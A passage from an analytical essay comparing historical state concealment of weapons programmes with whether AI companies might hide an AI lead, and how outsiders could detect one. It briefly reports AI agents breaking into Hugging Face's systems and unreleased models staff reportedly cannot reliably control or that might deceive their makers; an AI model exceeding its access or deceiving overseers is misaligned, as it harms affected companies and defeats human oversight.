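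Tirpitz could not hide Germany's naval buildup, because the Reichstag had to approve the funding. The navy laws of 1898 and 1900 publicly set the planned number of battleships at 19 and then 38. He tried instead to hide that the fleet was aimed at Britain. Bernhard von Bülow, the foreign secretary and later chancellor, was supposed to keep relations with Britain calm while the ships were being built. He compared Germany to a caterpillar that must be careful until it becomes a butterfly.

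But Tirpitz also needed votes, so his press bureau stirred up enthusiasm for the fleet. The 1900 law passed with the help of anger at Britain, whose navy had stopped German mail steamers during the Boer War. The memorandum attached to the law even stated that war with Germany had to be dangerous for the strongest naval power, which could only mean Britain.

By October 1902 Lord Selborne, the minister in charge of the Royal Navy, was telling the cabinet that Germany was building its fleet with a war against Britain in mind. Britain settled its colonial quarrels with France in 1904 and with Russia in 1907, which Tirpitz had assumed it could not do. It also brought battleships home and from 1906 built dreadnoughts, which made all older battleships obsolete. Early in 1907, according to the historian Jonathan Steinberg, parents in Kiel kept their children home from school because of a rumour that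 the British admiral John Fisher was coming. The expected end of the danger zone kept moving later. In 1909 Tirpitz told the chancellor that he needed five or six more years, and in December 1912, when the Kaiser and his commanders discussed war, he asked for another eighteen months.

Suspicion eventually made the British overreact. In 1909 the Admiralty feared that German yards were ordering guns and armour early to build ships faster than the navy law provided. Tirpitz denied it, but the British government approved eight dreadnoughts in one year, instead of the four it had first planned, to counter extra German ships that never appeared.

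Japan kept a narrower secret much better. Its treaty limits on warships expired at the end of 1936, and within fifteen months it had begun building two battleships, *Yamato* and *Musashi*. Each would displace about 64,000 tons, while the remaining treaty powers had agreed on a maximum of 35,000. Their 18-inch guns would be the largest on any battleship. Japanese planners thought the United States would be slow to match them because its battleships had to fit through the Panama Canal. The Nagasaki shipyard hid *Musashi* behind curtains of sisal rope, and used so much that local fishermen ran short. The navy falsely listed the guns' calibre as 40 centimetres, about 16 inches.

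Other navies learned only that Japan was building very large battleships. In February 1938 the United States, Britain and France asked Japan to promise that it would keep to 35,000 tons, and warned that they would otherwise feel free to exceed the limit themselves. Japan refused. The three governments had no reliable figure for the Japanese ships, but they took the refusal as a sign that Japan was exceeding the limit, and in June they raised their own to 45,000 tons. The American *Iowa* class was designed to the new limit.

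For most of the war, American naval intelligence still believed the Japanese battleships *Yamato* and *Musashi* had 16-inch guns. The mistake did the Americans little harm. Aircraft sank *Musashi* in October 1944 and *Yamato* in April 1945, and *Yamato* had fired its main guns at enemy ships in only one battle.

### Secret weapons programmes

The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs during the Second World War, is the usual example of a huge undertaking that stayed secret. It cost roughly $2 billion and employed about 125,000 people at its peak in 1944, most of whom did not know what they were making. The War Department hid the money in larger items of the army budget. In 1943 Senator Harry Truman, whose committee investigated war spending, asked about a vast plant in Washington state. He dropped the matter at the secretary of war's request. A few congressional leaders learned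 the project's purpose in 1944, but Truman got a full briefing only in April 1945, nearly two weeks after he became president.

The atomic bomb project stayed secret from Germany, where scientists had concluded that nobody could build a bomb in time for the war. When German physicists interned in England heard about Hiroshima, some at first refused to believe it. The Soviet Union, however, did find out. Soviet agents in Britain reported in 1941 that a bomb was feasible, and two physicists at the Los Alamos laboratory, Klaus Fuchs and Theodore Hall, later passed on details of the design. The Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov inferred that the project existed without help from spies, after noticing in 1942 that American scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission. He wrote to Stalin that they must be working on a weapon.

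The Soviet government had good evidence of the American bomb project three years before Hiroshima. It set up a small research project in 1943, but could not spare the factories and labour for a bomb until it had beaten Germany. Building the bomb then took four more years, and historians often credit Soviet spies with shortening the work by one or two years. The war with Germany probably delayed the Soviet response more than American secrecy did.

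The Soviet Union hid its own programme better. In July 1949 the CIA thought mid-1953 was the most likely date for a Soviet bomb, but the first test took place in Kazakhstan on 29 August 1949. An essay from the Modern War Institute at West Point recounts that British and American weather aircraft carrying paper filters picked up radioactive samples in the following days and weeks. Even then, some senior American officials "did not believe, or did not want to believe" that their monopoly was over, and needed further evidence. Truman announced the test in September, but in January 1953, days after leaving office, he told a reporter he was still not convinced that the Russians had the bomb.

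The filters could detect an explosion but not the years of preparation before it, so the Soviet Union already had a working weapon by the time the Americans had proof. The United States still had far more bombs and considered a preventive war, but rejected it.

The Soviet germ weapons programme stayed hidden for much longer. In 1972 the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which banned such weapons, and soon afterwards expanded its programme behind a supposedly civilian organisation called Biopreparat. Tens of thousands of people worked on anthrax, plague, smallpox and other diseases. Vaccine factories use much of the same equipment, so satellite photographs could prove little.

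In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The American government suspected that the Soviets had broken the treaty banning biological weapons. The Soviet government blamed infected meat, and in 1988 it sent doctors to the United States to explain the outbreak. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who had campaigned against germ weapons, found the account plausible. After the Soviet collapse he led the investigation that disproved it by showing that the victims had lived or worked along a narrow strip downwind of the plant.

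In October 1989, Vladimir Pasechnik, the head of a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain, and Western governments learned how large the Soviet germ weapons programme was. They complained to Mikhail Gorbachev in private, because they wanted his help in ending the Cold War, and were allowed to visit a few sites. Kanatjan Alibekov, Biopreparat's former deputy head, brought a fuller account to the United States in 1992, and President Boris Yeltsin admitted the programme that year. Secrecy had spared the Soviet Union a public scandal for about seventeen years and had given the United States no reason to resume the germ weapons work it ended in 1969.

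Large building sites are harder to hide than laboratories. In June 2021 Jeffrey Lewis and Decker Eveleth, researchers at the Middlebury Institute in California, used commercial satellite images to find about 120 missile silos under construction in the desert near Yumen, in north-western China. Within two months, other analysts had found two more silo fields, bringing the total to about 300. The builders had covered the holes with domed shelters, but anyone who had seen such shelters at a Chinese missile training area knew what to look for, and those at Yumen stood in a regular grid.

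Work at Yumen had gone on for more than a year by then. The US Strategic Command, which controls American nuclear forces, said the public was discovering what the command had been saying all along, so the US government had probably noticed the work earlier. It could not stop the work without attacking a nuclear power. In November 2021 the Pentagon forecast that China would have at least 1,000 warheads by 2030. The year before, it had estimated China's stockpile at a little over 200. China may not have tried very hard to keep the silos secret, since they are meant to deter an attack.

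### How often states have hidden a nuclear programme successfully

No one has counted how often concealment works in general, but *Seeking the Bomb* (2022), by the MIT political scientist Vipin Narang, comes close for nuclear weapons. Narang identified 29 states that seriously explored or pursued them. Of these, 19 actively tried to build them, and 10 succeeded.

Narang sorts the states that pursued nuclear weapons by strategy. Sprinters, such as the United States and the Soviet Union, built as fast as they could and had little reason to fear a preventive attack. Sheltered pursuers, such as Israel, had a major power that tolerated or protected their work. Hedgers stopped short of building a bomb but kept the option open. Hiders had enemies who might attack and no protector, so they put secrecy ahead of speed, hoping to present the world with a finished weapon. No sprinter or sheltered pursuer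 has failed, but only one of the ten hiders reached a bomb in secret. The table gives Narang's dates and briefly describes how each attempt ended.

| State | Years in hiding | How the attempt ended |
|---|---|---|
| South Korea | 1970–1974 | The United States found out and made it stop |
| Pakistan | 1972–1979 | The United States found out, but later tolerated the programme |
| South Africa | 1974–1979 | Built a bomb |
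| Taiwan | 1974–1988 | A senior scientist informed the United States, which shut it down |
| Yugoslavia | 1974–1987 | The government gave it up |
| Iraq | 1981–1991 | Defeat in the Gulf War brought in inspectors |
| Libya | 1981–2003 | Gave it up after the interception of a shipment of centrifuge parts |
| Algeria | 1986–1992 | Foreign intelligence found its reactor, and it accepted inspections |
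| Iran | 1987–2003 | An exile group exposed two sites, and Iran stopped short of a weapon |
| Syria | 2000–2007 | Israel bombed the reactor |

Foreign governments or exiles exposed seven of the ten attempts while work was under way. The typical attempt lasted eight or nine years. South Africa needed only five years, so it succeeded partly because of speed as well as secrecy. It had also done much of the preparation openly as a civilian programme.

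One success in ten is a rough guide at best. Even if the attempts were independent and all had the same odds, the result would be compatible with a true success rate anywhere from under 1 percent to about 45 percent. The count also depends on how Narang classifies the cases. He counts Pakistan first as a failed hider and then as a successful sheltered pursuer, because the United States came to need its help after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. Switzer (2024), in *Seeking The Bomb*, a review in a US military journal, calls Narang's theory a useful heuristic, not a testable statistical model. He objects, for example, that Narang considers whether a state has a formal defence treaty, when he should consider whether the state trusts its protector.

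Even at such poor odds, a state may have reason to try. In Debs and Monteiro's model, a state that escapes notice one time in ten should still arm if the gain is more than ten times the cost, and a frightened government may value a bomb that highly. Narang told MIT News, in *How countries go nuclear and why some do not*, that leaders often expect to lose the programme but not the regime if they are caught. Bashar al-Assad lost his reactor in 2007 and ruled Syria for another seventeen years, although the rulers of Iraq and Libya did eventually fall to American-led attacks.

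Assad nearly got a nuclear reactor running in secret. American and Israeli satellites had photographed the building for years, but analysts had not been concerned. It had no air defences and little traffic, and rubbish lay around it as if it were derelict. In March 2007 Israeli agents copied the laptop of the head of Syria's atomic energy agency and learned that the building held a near copy of a North Korean reactor. Israel had taken years to notice the reactor, but eight of its aircraft destroyed it six months later, on 6 September. Narang thinks that Syria was only weeks from loading the fuel, after which bombing would have risked serious contamination.

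### Why South Africa succeeded

South Africa's government feared Soviet-backed forces in neighbouring Angola and Mozambique, and its racial policies had left it with few friends. In 1974 Prime Minister John Vorster secretly approved the development of a nuclear explosive. Engineers built an enrichment plant at Valindaba, a Zulu name that Narang translates as "we don't talk about this at all". Vorster kept inspectors out by claiming they might reveal a new industrial process, which was partly true and hard to refute.

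Some clues were public. In 1976 the air force issued a press release about practising toss bombing, in which a pilot releases the bomb while climbing, a technique usually associated with nuclear weapons. American analysts had nothing to connect it with and dismissed it.

In the summer of 1977 South Africa prepared an underground test in the Kalahari Desert of a nuclear device without the enriched uranium that would make it explode. As cover, the army tried out a rocket launcher at the same site. The Soviet Union detected the preparations, probably by satellite, and in early August its leader, Leonid Brezhnev, wrote to President Carter. American officials replied that they had no evidence of a weapons programme and asked for the coordinates. Within two weeks they were convinced. Britain, France and West Germany joined the two superpowers in pressing Prime Minister Vorster, and he abandoned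 the site.

The rivals had therefore noticed, believed and acted within a month. But they had only stopped a test, and South Africa could build weapons without one. The exposure made the programme more secretive and more determined. The enrichment plant kept running and began to produce highly enriched uranium in January 1978. The new prime minister, P. W. Botha, approved a plan for seven weapons that autumn, and engineers designed smaller devices that they could move to a test site and fire quickly. South Africa had its first complete device by November 1979.

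Narang told MIT News that South Africa's concealment worked because the United States had poor coverage of the Southern Hemisphere and because South Africa was very good at disguising what its enrichment plant could do. According to the same article, President F. W. de Klerk's 1993 announcement that the country had built and dismantled nuclear weapons came to "a largely surprised world". But Pabian (1995), who had followed the programme for the US Department of Energy for more than twenty years, writes in *South Africa's Nuclear Weapon Program* that after 1977 the question was less whether South Africa would build weapons than how far it had got. By the time Ronald Reagan was president, he says, American officials accepted that South Africa was in effect a nuclear power. In early 1983 a State Department official said it was too late to cut off nuclear cooperation, because "denial has not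 worked and it won't work".

Pabian had a professional interest in showing that American experts had not been fooled. His account is convincing for the years after August 1977, but not before, when the United States needed a tip from the Soviet Union. So secrecy protected South Africa while it was building the enrichment plant, but later the country was safe largely because nobody was prepared to bomb it and because the Reagan administration wanted its help against Soviet influence in the region. Pabian adds that South Africa had equipped its plant when international export controls were still weak, so tightening them later had little effect.

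South Africa planned to reveal its nuclear bombs in a crisis. If it faced invasion, it would tell Western governments about them privately, then carry out a test if they still did not intervene. In the autumn of 1988, during a fragile ceasefire in Angola, it reopened a test shaft so that it would be ready. To avoid revealing its strength too early, it covered the shaft with an iron shed and placed fibreglass tanks nearby to suggest an ordinary range.

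### Where the responses broke down

The table below groups the cases by the step in the response chain where the rival failed. The Manhattan Project appears twice because Germany and the Soviet Union failed at different steps.

| Step that failed | Case | How long the secret held | What the secrecy gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | Manhattan Project, against Germany | The whole project | Germany did not revive its own bomb effort |
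| Notice | Soviet atomic bomb | Until the test in 1949 | The United States expected several more years of monopoly |
| Notice | Japan's large battleships | About seven years for the gun size | Little, because rivals raised their limits anyway |
| Believe | Soviet germ weapons | About seventeen years, with strong suspicions after seven | No scandal and no American programme in reply |
| Decide | South Africa | About three years | Time to build an enrichment plant |
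| Decide | Pakistan | Less than seven years | A start on the bomb before the United States chose to tolerate it |
| Act | Manhattan Project, against the Soviet Union | Hardly at all | Little, because the war delayed the Soviet response |
| Act | China's missile silos | Little more than a year at most | Little, because the United States could not have stopped the work |
| None | Prussia's reserves | About three years | Some 20,000 extra trained men |
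| None | Tirpitz's fleet | About five years for its purpose | A few years before Britain reacted |
| None | Syria's reactor | About seven years | Nothing |

Interwar Germany and China after 1989 are mainly similar to South Africa and Pakistan, because their rivals knew enough to respond and chose not to. The secrets that escaped notice were mostly technical, hidden in laboratories or inside a ship's hull. No state in the table hid a general rise in its power. Tirpitz came closest to trying, but he had to publish his shipbuilding programme to fund it.

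Secrets also often came out because of a person or an accident. Pasechnik defected, a Taiwanese scientist informed on his own programme, and a Syrian official had his laptop copied. Such events happen irregularly, so a secret kept for ten years may still be exposed the next day.

### Secrets that never came out

The record leaves out any state whose hidden strength was never discovered. South Africa is on Narang's list of successes because de Klerk announced the programme more than thirteen years after the first bomb. If he had melted the weapons down and said nothing, historians might have only the suspicions of 1977, and the success rate would appear to be zero. If two more states had built bombs that nobody has discovered, the true rate would be three in twelve, or 25 percent.

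The figure also leaves out undiscovered failures, which would lower it. Several governments may have started secret work and dropped it without leaving a trace. For nuclear weapons, both gaps are probably small, because uranium plants are large and a government usually wants its enemies to know about a finished bomb. The gaps could be much larger for germ weapons, code-breaking or software, which need less space and may be most useful while secret.

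Much of what historians know about concealment comes from regimes that were defeated or collapsed. Allied investigators questioned the designers of *Yamato* after Japan surrendered, and Meselson could work in Sverdlovsk because the Soviet Union had collapsed. Governments that won or stayed in power have opened fewer of their files, so failures may be easier to find than successes.

A government hides a nuclear programme because it has powerful enemies determined to stop it, so it would face a high risk of failure whatever it did. The American and Soviet bomb projects were also highly secret, but Narang counts them as sprints because nobody was likely to attack them. His success rate of one in ten therefore describes weak states hiding from stronger ones. A great power would probably do better, though mainly because its rivals would hesitate to attack it even if they knew what it was doing.

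Another error is to credit secrecy when rivals knew and held back. While Pakistan built its bomb in the 1980s, the United States put the war against the Soviets in Afghanistan ahead of stopping Pakistan, according to *Seeking the Bomb*, the Arms Control Association's summary of Narang's argument. The case can look like successful deception because Pakistan's leaders denied they were building a bomb.

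Governments make this error easier by pretending not to know. The political scientists Allison Carnegie and Austin Carson, whom Narang cites, found that states sometimes keep quiet about another state's nuclear violations. They may fear that publicity would weaken faith in the rules or prompt neighbours to start their own programmes. Israel did not officially admit bombing Syria's reactor until 2018, partly so that Assad could avoid retaliating. Anyone judging by public statements alone would have thought for years that Israel knew nothing about the reactor.

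## Why an AI leader would hide its lead, and what leaders have disclosed

States that pursued nuclear weapons in secret usually tried to hide the whole programme. A leading AI company can seldom do that, because it sells AI to the public. It can still hide that a particular model exists, how capable its models are, or how it makes them. Competitors who learn what a model can do know what is possible and may try harder to match it. If they also learn how the company made the model, they can copy it.

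The company also has several audiences, and it fears and wants different things from each.

| Audience | What the leader might fear | What the leader might want |
|---|---|---|
| Rival companies | They race harder or copy its methods | Agreement on common safety limits |
| Foreign states | Theft, sabotage or a crash programme of their own | Caution in dealing with a stronger opponent |
| Its own government | Regulation, a forced halt or nationalisation | Contracts and protection from spies |
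| The public | A backlash over jobs or safety | Customers, investors and recruits |

### Motives for secrecy

Daniel Kokotajlo is a former OpenAI employee who now leads a forecasting group. He expects that the first company to build AI that matches the best humans at every intellectual task will keep quiet about it for months while using it to automate its own research. In AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*, he predicts that the company's leaders will fear a public backlash, competitors who race harder to catch up, and enemies who might get the project shut down or slowed.

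He also thinks they would tell the White House. If an employee raised the alarm and the president knew nothing about the project, the government might close it. A president who already knew would be more likely to regard the employee as a traitor. But a company could also hide its progress from the president, because a government that understood how powerful the system was might nationalise it. The government itself could also insist on secrecy, since it usually classifies large military projects.

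Fear of theft mainly gives a company reason to hide its methods. Leopold Aschenbrenner, another former OpenAI researcher, argued in his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness* that AI companies needed to protect both the weights, which are the large file of numbers that makes up a finished model, and the technical ideas behind the model. By then, he wrote, the leading companies had stopped publishing their advances. As evidence that a business can guard such ideas, he cited trading firms that keep their advantage even though an hour's conversation with a competitor could give all of it away. Everyone knows that these firms make money, so an AI company could also protect its methods without hiding its strength.

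A company that announces its strength makes itself a more tempting target. Delaney and Acharya (2025) point out in *The Hidden AI Frontier* that a country wanting to catch up completely would have to steal a model while it was still internal, because a model is months old by the time the public can use it. They add that stealing a model could be far more attractive than training one, which then cost close to $1 billion and needed chips that the United States was trying to keep from its adversaries.

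Secrecy can keep rivals from racing harder only if they are not already racing as hard as they can. Kokotajlo used to think that announcing milestones would speed rivals up. He now believes that they will go about as fast as they can anyway, and that the Chinese government will find out what is happening even if the American public does not. If he is right, a company would gain little over its rivals by hiding its lead, just as a strong state in Slantchev's model gains nothing by feigning weakness to a rival that has already mobilised. The company would mainly deceive voters and legislators, much as the Manhattan Project hid its work more successfully from Congress than from Stalin.

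His argument applies better to companies than to governments. A company that already spends all it can raise on chips can do little more in response to a rival's lead, but a government could still do much more. Aschenbrenner thought in 2024 that China's leaders were not yet convinced of AI's importance and so were not spying as hard as they could. News of a large American lead could convince them.

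### Reasons to advertise, and which would last

So far, AI companies have had strong reasons to show what they can do. They need customers to pay for their models and investors to pay for computers. OpenAI raised $40 billion in a single funding round in 2025, when hundreds of millions of people were using its products. A reputation for being ahead also makes hiring easier.

Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, gives influence as another reason to lead openly. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he writes that he asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them. He says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice, and that the method works best for the company in the lead. Governments also have a reason to reveal a lead, which is to deter rivals.

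Some of these reasons would weaken if AI did most of the research. A company with thousands of AI researchers would have less need to impress human ones. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026), in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, argues that the leader would also lose interest in its customers, because it could earn far more by reaching superintelligence first than by selling today's models. Releasing a model takes work that doesn't help the company's own research, including building safeguards against misuse, dealing with lawyers and cloud partners, and training the model for tasks such as designing slides. If each release threatened another group of jobs, the company might fear that the government would intervene.

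Patel adds that the same release delay would hide more progress as research got faster. If public models trailed internal ones by four months and AI made research five times as fast, the gap would equal twenty months of progress at the old pace.

Money would probably remain a reason for openness longer than recruitment would, because the company would still have to pay for chips, but it would not have to sell its best model. One researcher interviewed for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) expected companies to train a large model, keep it to themselves, and sell smaller models trained to imitate it. The smaller models would be cheaper to run, and selling only those would stop competitors from imitating the large model directly. Outsiders would see the smaller models improve but could only guess how capable the large one was.

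A private company can tell a few investors about its progress in confidence, but American rules generally bar a listed company from giving important news only to selected shareholders unless they agree to keep it secret. Anthropic has faced this restriction since its shares began trading in November 2026.

Of the 20 AI researchers who gave a clear answer in the interviews, half thought companies would keep models capable of AI research in-house, and only a fifth thought companies would release them. Others expected commercial pressure, leaks and the industry's habit of boasting to spread the capabilities anyway. The sample is too small to support a forecast.

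### How long companies have kept models internal

Internal deployment can give a company a hidden lead only when the model is unreleased, because outsiders can test a released one. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) separates models that do sensitive work inside a company, such as AI research, from models that only the company can use. Anthropic's staff, for example, may do their research with the same Claude that anyone can buy.

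Kokotajlo guessed that three to nine months typically passed between the moment a new capability first existed and its public announcement. The known cases mostly fit that guess or fall below it:

| Model | When the company had it | When it told outsiders | When the public could use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | About six months before release | March 2023 | March 2023 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (Anthropic) | Trained between January and April 2024 | June 2024 | June 2024 |
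| Mathematics olympiad model (OpenAI) | By July 2025 | July 2025 | Not for months |
| Claude Mythos Preview (Anthropic) | February 2026 | April 2026, after a leak in March | June 2026, as part of the same class of models |
| Research mathematics model (OpenAI) | By October 2026 | By October 2026 | Still unreleased in late November 2026 |

The dates for Claude 3.5 Sonnet come from Amodei's remark in January 2025 that Anthropic had trained it nine to twelve months earlier. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) gives the figure for GPT-4 and adds that employees appear to have used Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 before their release.

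OpenAI held GPT-4 back for about six months and Anthropic held its Mythos models back for about four, so these dates do not show that companies are waiting longer to release models. But a month now matters more than it did in 2023. Amodei (2026) wrote in September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, that AI had been advancing much faster since about that summer.

Anthropic held Mythos back because the model was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. It gave access only to a small group of partners working on cyber defence until June, when it had stronger safeguards. According to *"I take responsibility": Amodei defends Anthropic's race to the top* (Constantin, 2026), Amodei later wrote that "we likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead".

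This was close to the opposite of concealment, because Anthropic told its rivals how strong the model was but kept them from using it. Actual secrecy lasted only from February until late March, when *Fortune* reported on a draft announcement that Anthropic had left in an unsecured data store. By October, Anthropic said that GLM-5.3, a Chinese model, nearly matched Mythos at exploiting software flaws. So China needed at most eight months to come close in this one field, and Anthropic's models were on general sale for about half of that time. These dates don't show whether the announcement made the Chinese developers work faster.

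OpenAI has twice disclosed unreleased models by announcing their mathematical results. In July 2025 it said that one had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading competition for school pupils, and that it would not release the model for months. In October 2026 it published hundreds of research results from another unreleased model and warned that some could contain errors. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reports that an Anthropic mathematician has used an unreleased version of Claude to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a problem more than 150 years old.

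A company can demonstrate its strength efficiently with a mathematical proof, because mathematicians can check the proof without using the model or learning how the company trained it. A weaker company could not produce the proof, so it is the kind of signal that Fearon's strong state needs. The proof has to be correct, though, and hundreds of long proofs take time to check.

Mills spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with the debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI. They told her that both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than anything on sale, that staff could not reliably control them, and that some people wanted to reserve future models for internal use. All of them were anonymous, and the companies' published replies do not confirm the size of the gap. Her sources gave safety as the reason, not a wish to mislead competitors. But whatever the motive, if the companies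 stopped releasing their best models, outsiders would lose their best way of measuring the lead.

Patel rejects the safety argument. If a company cannot trust a model with the public, he writes, it should not trust the model to build its successor, which is more dangerous. He is convincing about models that might deceive their makers, but less so about misuse, because a model could be acceptable for internal use and still too dangerous to release. A company can choose and watch the few hundred employees who use an internal model, while a public model has to refuse anyone in the world who wants help with a biological weapon.

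### What the companies have published

On 22 November 2026 OpenAI published figures that AI companies normally treat as trade secrets. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Jakub Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, explained how well the company's models had learned to predict text. He conceded that this would show competitors more clearly where OpenAI stood, but thought the industry urgently needed a common measure on which to base safety limits.

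Before an AI company teaches a model to answer questions, it trains the model to predict the next token, a word or part of a word, in a huge collection of text. To test the model, the company shows it text it has not seen and records the probability it gave to each token that actually came next. Log-perplexity is the average of the negative logarithms of those probabilities, so a lower figure means better prediction. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits, Warns Of Major Breakthroughs* lists what OpenAI observed as the figure fell:

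- at about 0.99, GPT-3.5 could hold a fluent conversation
- at about 0.91, GPT-4 could usefully reason step by step
- below 0.8, models became much stronger at cybersecurity and mathematics
- at about 0.76, a model began to solve long-standing mathematical problems, one after another.

Pachocki expects more new abilities between 0.68 and 0.70 but does not know what they will be. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI's graph also shows a gap between GPT-6.2 and the company's next internal model. OpenAI has thus confirmed part of what Mills's sources told her, in more detail than a company trying to hide its lead would offer.

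The measure still leaves out progress made in later stages of training, which is where OpenAI made most of its gains between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. The two models scored about the same, although GPT-5.2 came out almost three years later and was far more capable. Outsiders also cannot repeat the test. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*, OpenAI ran it on its own computer code, and no other company has published comparable figures. OpenAI would have published the same graph whether it wanted to promote safety limits, advertise its lead, or both.

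Anthropic has published a more direct measure of whether AI is taking over AI research. In September 2026 it reported that Claude "led" 26 percent of its research and development work in August, up from under 1 percent in February, although people still supervised that work. Its own models made the ratings. Mowshowitz recounts in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI included the figure in a list of reasons to doubt the company's commitment to safety. A company that expects critics to use its figures against it has less reason to publish more of them.

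Some news reached the public late or through documents written for other readers. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that Anthropic listed a delay of more than a month in training its next model among the risks in the prospectus it filed on 26 October 2026. On 30 November, Amodei presented the same delay to the public as a safety measure. OpenAI said in September that it was pausing the training of its most capable models, but it didn't give the dates of the pause, 20 September to 1 October, until 18 November, according to unwire.hk's *Anthropic、OpenAI 開發中模型 實力太強難以控制 員工憂無法安全推出* (2026). The public learned of some other unreleased models because they had misbehaved, as when OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July 2026.

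None of these delays proves that a company was trying to hide its strength, and a pause would in any case make it look slower. But outsiders could not have checked any of the dates. *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* (Ball, 2026) quotes Amodei admitting as much about Anthropic's long safety reports: "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit".

Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies with much the same access as employees. Mowshowitz believes they have not fully kept this promise. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, he attributes this partly to the companies' desire to protect their intellectual property. An evaluator who sees enough to judge how capable a model is may also learn how the company made it.

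Current laws let companies disclose little about their internal models. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) finds that the rules exempt "research" but not "deployment", and that the line between the two is unclear enough for a company to keep a working internal system outside the rules. The company's choices about that system still determine which models the public gets and when.

Amodei wants the law to make companies wait 60 to 90 days before they use a much stronger model to develop the next one. Anthropic has begun with a 14-day wait as an experiment. Lifland (2026) estimates in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that the longer wait would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two months. But a company could obey such a law and still keep the model secret. Patel therefore proposes that the model must also have been public for at least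 90 days before the company uses it to develop the next one. This would prevent the company from using a hidden model to build a stronger hidden model, which is how an undetected lead would grow fastest. His rule would need inspectors, since a company willing to hide a model could also hide what it was using the model for.

### Chips, travel limits and classified projects

Governments have their own reasons to hide progress in AI. Amodei wants the United States to negotiate with China over the pace of development. NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?* reports that he thinks any agreement with an authoritarian government must deal with secret violations. China's record with computer chips helps explain the concern.

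In the clearest confirmed case, the Chinese company Huawei began selling a new phone in August 2023 without the usual announcement. The American commerce secretary, whose department runs the export controls on chips, was visiting China at the time. Engineers at the research firm TechInsights took the phone apart and found a chip that the Chinese manufacturer SMIC had made by a more advanced process than the controls were meant to allow. Earlier that month, Bloomberg had reported that the American chip industry's trade association had accused Huawei of building a network of secret factories under other companies' names.

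In December 2025 Reuters reported a more ambitious project. People familiar with the work said engineers in a guarded laboratory in Shenzhen had built a prototype of an extreme ultraviolet lithography machine. Such machines print the most advanced chips, and only the Dutch company ASML sells them. Former ASML employees worked at the laboratory, some under false names. The prototype could produce the necessary light but had not yet made a working chip. The government was aiming for working chips by 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic.

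The report rests on anonymous sources, and China has not confirmed it. If it is accurate, the secrecy had helped keep foreign estimates low. In April 2025, when the prototype apparently already existed, ASML's chief executive said China would need "many, many years" to develop the technology. But the false names may also have been meant to protect former ASML employees, whom the company could sue for passing on its secrets.

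China has also tried to limit what its AI experts might tell foreigners. In early 2025 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that officials had advised leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid travelling to the United States. The officials feared that the travellers might reveal confidential information about China's progress, or that the United States might detain them. Other reporting said that some employees of the Chinese AI company DeepSeek had to hand in their passports. These accounts also came from unnamed sources, and they describe advice and company rules, not a general ban.

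The dispute over DeepSeek's chips is harder to settle. The company wrote that it trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips, which Nvidia designed to comply with the American export controls of the time. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimated that DeepSeek had access to about 50,000 chips of the same generation. Both figures could be right, because a company can have many more chips than it uses for one training run. In June 2025 an American official told Reuters that DeepSeek had also obtained large numbers of the more powerful H100, which the United States did not allow Nvidia to sell to China. Nvidia replied that DeepSeek had used lawfully acquired H800s.

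If DeepSeek did understate how many chips it had, it was both concealing and bluffing. It would have hidden its computing power, and perhaps how it got it, while making its engineers look more efficient than they were. An American official who believed the low figure would have underestimated China's supply of chips and overestimated its engineers' skill.

In the United States, the government and AI companies have announced several classified uses of AI. In January 2025 OpenAI agreed to install one of its models on a supercomputer at Los Alamos for work on nuclear security. In June Anthropic introduced versions of Claude for agencies that handle secret information, and in July the Pentagon awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. The public knows that these projects exist and who supplies them, but not what the agencies do with the models.

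In November 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to build AI as capable as humans. A year later President Trump launched the Genesis Mission, which gives AI developers access to government laboratories and data, but he did so by public order. No public evidence confirms that the government is secretly training a model ahead of the companies' own. Doing so would take many of the chips and researchers that the companies are competing for, so the government's easiest way to gain a secret lead would be to classify one that a company already had.

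## How a hidden AI lead would be noticed

To get ahead in AI, a company or government needs buildings, electricity, chips, people and ideas. Outsiders can photograph the buildings and estimate how many chips exist, but they usually learn about the work inside only when somebody publishes it, talks about it or steals it. A lead that comes from owning more chips is therefore much easier to notice than one that comes from using them better.

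### Buildings, power and cooling

Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains how the research institute tracks AI data centres for a public database. Its staff find sites through news reports, company announcements and social media, and sometimes by luck, as when they came across Amazon and Microsoft sites while studying a Meta site in Ohio. In satellite images they look for cooling units with fans, rows of backup generators and an electrical substation, which together distinguish an AI data centre from a warehouse.

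Cooling equipment is a good clue to how much power the chips use, because almost all of that power turns into heat. The staff count the cooling units, measure their fans and apply a formula:

power for computing = capacity of each cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

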